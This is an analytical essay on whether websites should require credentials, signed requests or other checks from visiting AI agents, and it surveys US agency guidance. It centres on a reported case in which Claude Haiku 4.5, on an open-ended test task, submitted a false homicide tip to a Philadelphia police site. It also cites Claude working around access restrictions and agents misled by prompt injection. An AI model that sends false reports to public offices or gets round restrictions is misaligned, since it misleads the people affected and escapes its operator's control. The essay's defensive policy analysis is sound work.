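On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about unsolved killings. It indicated that it might have information about one of them, although it had none. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site's records showed the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

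Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the submission and the notification, 72 passed before Anthropic knew and nine more before it told anyone in Philadelphia.

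A credential requirement would probably not have kept this agent out. Anthropic was the developer, operator and principal, and it is the kind of company that would have valid credentials. A requirement might have helped if Anthropic had limited the agent to reading pages and the site had checked for that limit. But the site's form is for people, and an agent that fills it in through a browser looks like a person. To prevent this, the police would have to demand proof of personhood from everyone, including frightened witnesses. If that demand deterred one real tip about a murder, it could easily do more damage than a false tip in a spam folder.

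A test result would not have helped much either, unless the laboratory had happened to test how the agent handles a sensitive form during an open-ended task.

Signing requests is the most promising way to shorten the delay. If Anthropic's test agents had signed theirs, the site could have seen on 18 July that the tip came from an Anthropic machine, and an automatic notice could have gone to the company that day. The company would have to sign its requests and the site would have to check the signatures, but the site wouldn't need to exclude unsigned visitors. The signed tip might still have sat in the spam folder with the others.

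Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour, one of which is Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. A credential check is another restriction of this type, so an agent with a task to finish might also respond to a refusal by looking for a way in that doesn't require a credential.

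Anthropic's own controls could have prevented the submission. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends limiting an agent's network access in training and tests, where possible to a strict list of approved sites, and routing the traffic through a monitored gateway. A gateway that blocked form submissions would have stopped the tip, and one that recorded them could have shortened the 72 days. The guidance also recommends that companies set up channels for reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them after an incident.

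Such a channel doesn't help someone who doesn't know anything has happened. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The Philadelphia police are a fair example, since they depended entirely on Anthropic to find the problem and admit it.

### Cheaper measures

Making operators pay for the harm their agents cause doesn't require checking credentials before granting access, and it gives companies with money a reason to supervise their agents. It works badly against fraudsters nobody can find. It could also discourage admissions like Anthropic's, so hiding an incident has to carry a larger penalty than the incident itself.

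Deposits deter abuse by strangers if the harm is visible quickly. If an airline took a $20 deposit for each seat held and returned it when the agent bought or released the seat in time, an agent that blocked 1,000 seats and abandoned them would lose $20,000. False refund claims are harder to deter this way. If a claim is worth $300 and the airline catches one false claim in five, a fraudster gains $300 four times for each deposit he loses, so the deposit would have to exceed $1,200 to make fraud unprofitable. Few honest passengers would put up that much to get $300 back.

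Rate limits are cheaper still and don't require a name, but they restrain quantity only. One false tip is under any limit.

The Philadelphia site's spam marking is an example of judging conduct instead of credentials. It stopped the tip without anyone knowing that an AI had sent it, which weakens the claim that no less burdensome measure works as well. But filters make mistakes too, and nobody knows how many true tips end up in the site's spam folder. A tip line also has much less evidence for checking its filter than a shop does, since a shop can use later complaints and disputed payments.

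Human approval is the strongest check when the service asks the customer directly, because a misled agent can't answer for the customer. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* advises keeping approval requests for rare, high-impact steps, because people stop reading frequent prompts. In Philadelphia the agent was running a test, so there was no customer to ask.

Some of these measures work better with a credential, because a court needs to know whom to hold liable and a bank needs to know whose phone to send the approval request to. The fifth premise is strongest where the harm appears late and the sender can disappear in the meantime, and weakest for small, frequent actions whose harm appears immediately.

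### Grading the requirement by the stakes

A service can therefore ask for more as more depends on the answer. One possible scale looks like this:

| Action | Main danger | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | Too many requests | None, up to a rate limit |
| Run thousands of searches | Overload and bulk copying | Signed requests or anonymous tokens |
| Send a tip to a public office | False information | The operator's signature if an agent sends it, nothing new for people |
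| Buy a ticket | A purchase the customer never allowed | A mandate with a spending cap |
| Manage an account for months | A misled agent | A mandate and a recent test result |
| Pay someone new | Theft | The customer's approval, which the bank requests itself |
| Open an account | Fraud in another person's name | Proof of the customer's identity, and her approval |

The break-even calculation explains the two ends of the scale. If a lost fare search costs an airline one cent, a harmful search would have to cost more than seven cents to justify a requirement, and most harmful searches probably cost much less. If refusing an honest agent makes a bank spend $50 opening the account by hand, a harmful application would have to cost about $350 to justify one, and a fraudulent account can easily cost more than that. The real proportions will differ for each action, so a service should measure them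 before adopting this scale or any other.

People can also avoid a stricter grade by staying just below its threshold. A thief could make ten purchases of $399 instead of one for $3,990, so caps have to cover total spending over a period as well as each payment. Reading can be high-stakes too. An agent that only reads a customer's bank statements can collect enough information for a convincing scam call, so reading private pages should be graded higher than reading public ones.

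The tip line is the hardest case because an honest operator would sign its agent's tips, but a dishonest one could send them as if a person had written them. The requirement therefore catches operators who make mistakes but leaves those who lie to the spam filter, so it handles them no worse than the present arrangement does.

### What US agencies have proposed

US agencies have so far mostly offered guidance and plans. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST took comments until 2 April. According to WorkOS, a software company, NIST asks in the paper how an organisation should identify its agents, and treats chains in which one agent calls another as an open question.

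The project's main limit is that it does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out. It therefore does not yet address the airline's difficulty with an unfamiliar visiting agent. NIST's demonstration would be more useful to a company that wants to keep track of its own agents.

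In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity. On 9 November it released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them (NIST, 2026), with comments open until 18 December. A shared vocabulary of attacks could help laboratories describe what they have tested, but the draft doesn't set up any certificate.

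The October guidance on incidents is voluntary too. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Unauthorised communication with outsiders can count, so the definition could cover cases like the one in Philadelphia. But NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that follow a hostile prompt injection as instructed, so they don't regard an agent misled by a travel blog as mainly a control incident, and the traveller with the useless 5 a.m. ticket would need another remedy.

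US intelligence agencies want the AI agents on their own networks to have identities. In August, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said that agents will request, store and process data as people and devices do. He called for "a common identity system" as the starting point, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The government did not yet have one that worked across agencies, and his office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

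Cossa's case for a requirement is stronger than an airline's. An agency can issue credentials to its own agents, so nearly all the honest ones will have them, and it can refuse everything else without losing customers. In the invented example, that would be like raising the honest share from 95% to almost 100%. A public website doesn't have this control over its visitors. Binding rules such as the Illinois audit law apply to large developers and don't require a visiting agent to show anything.
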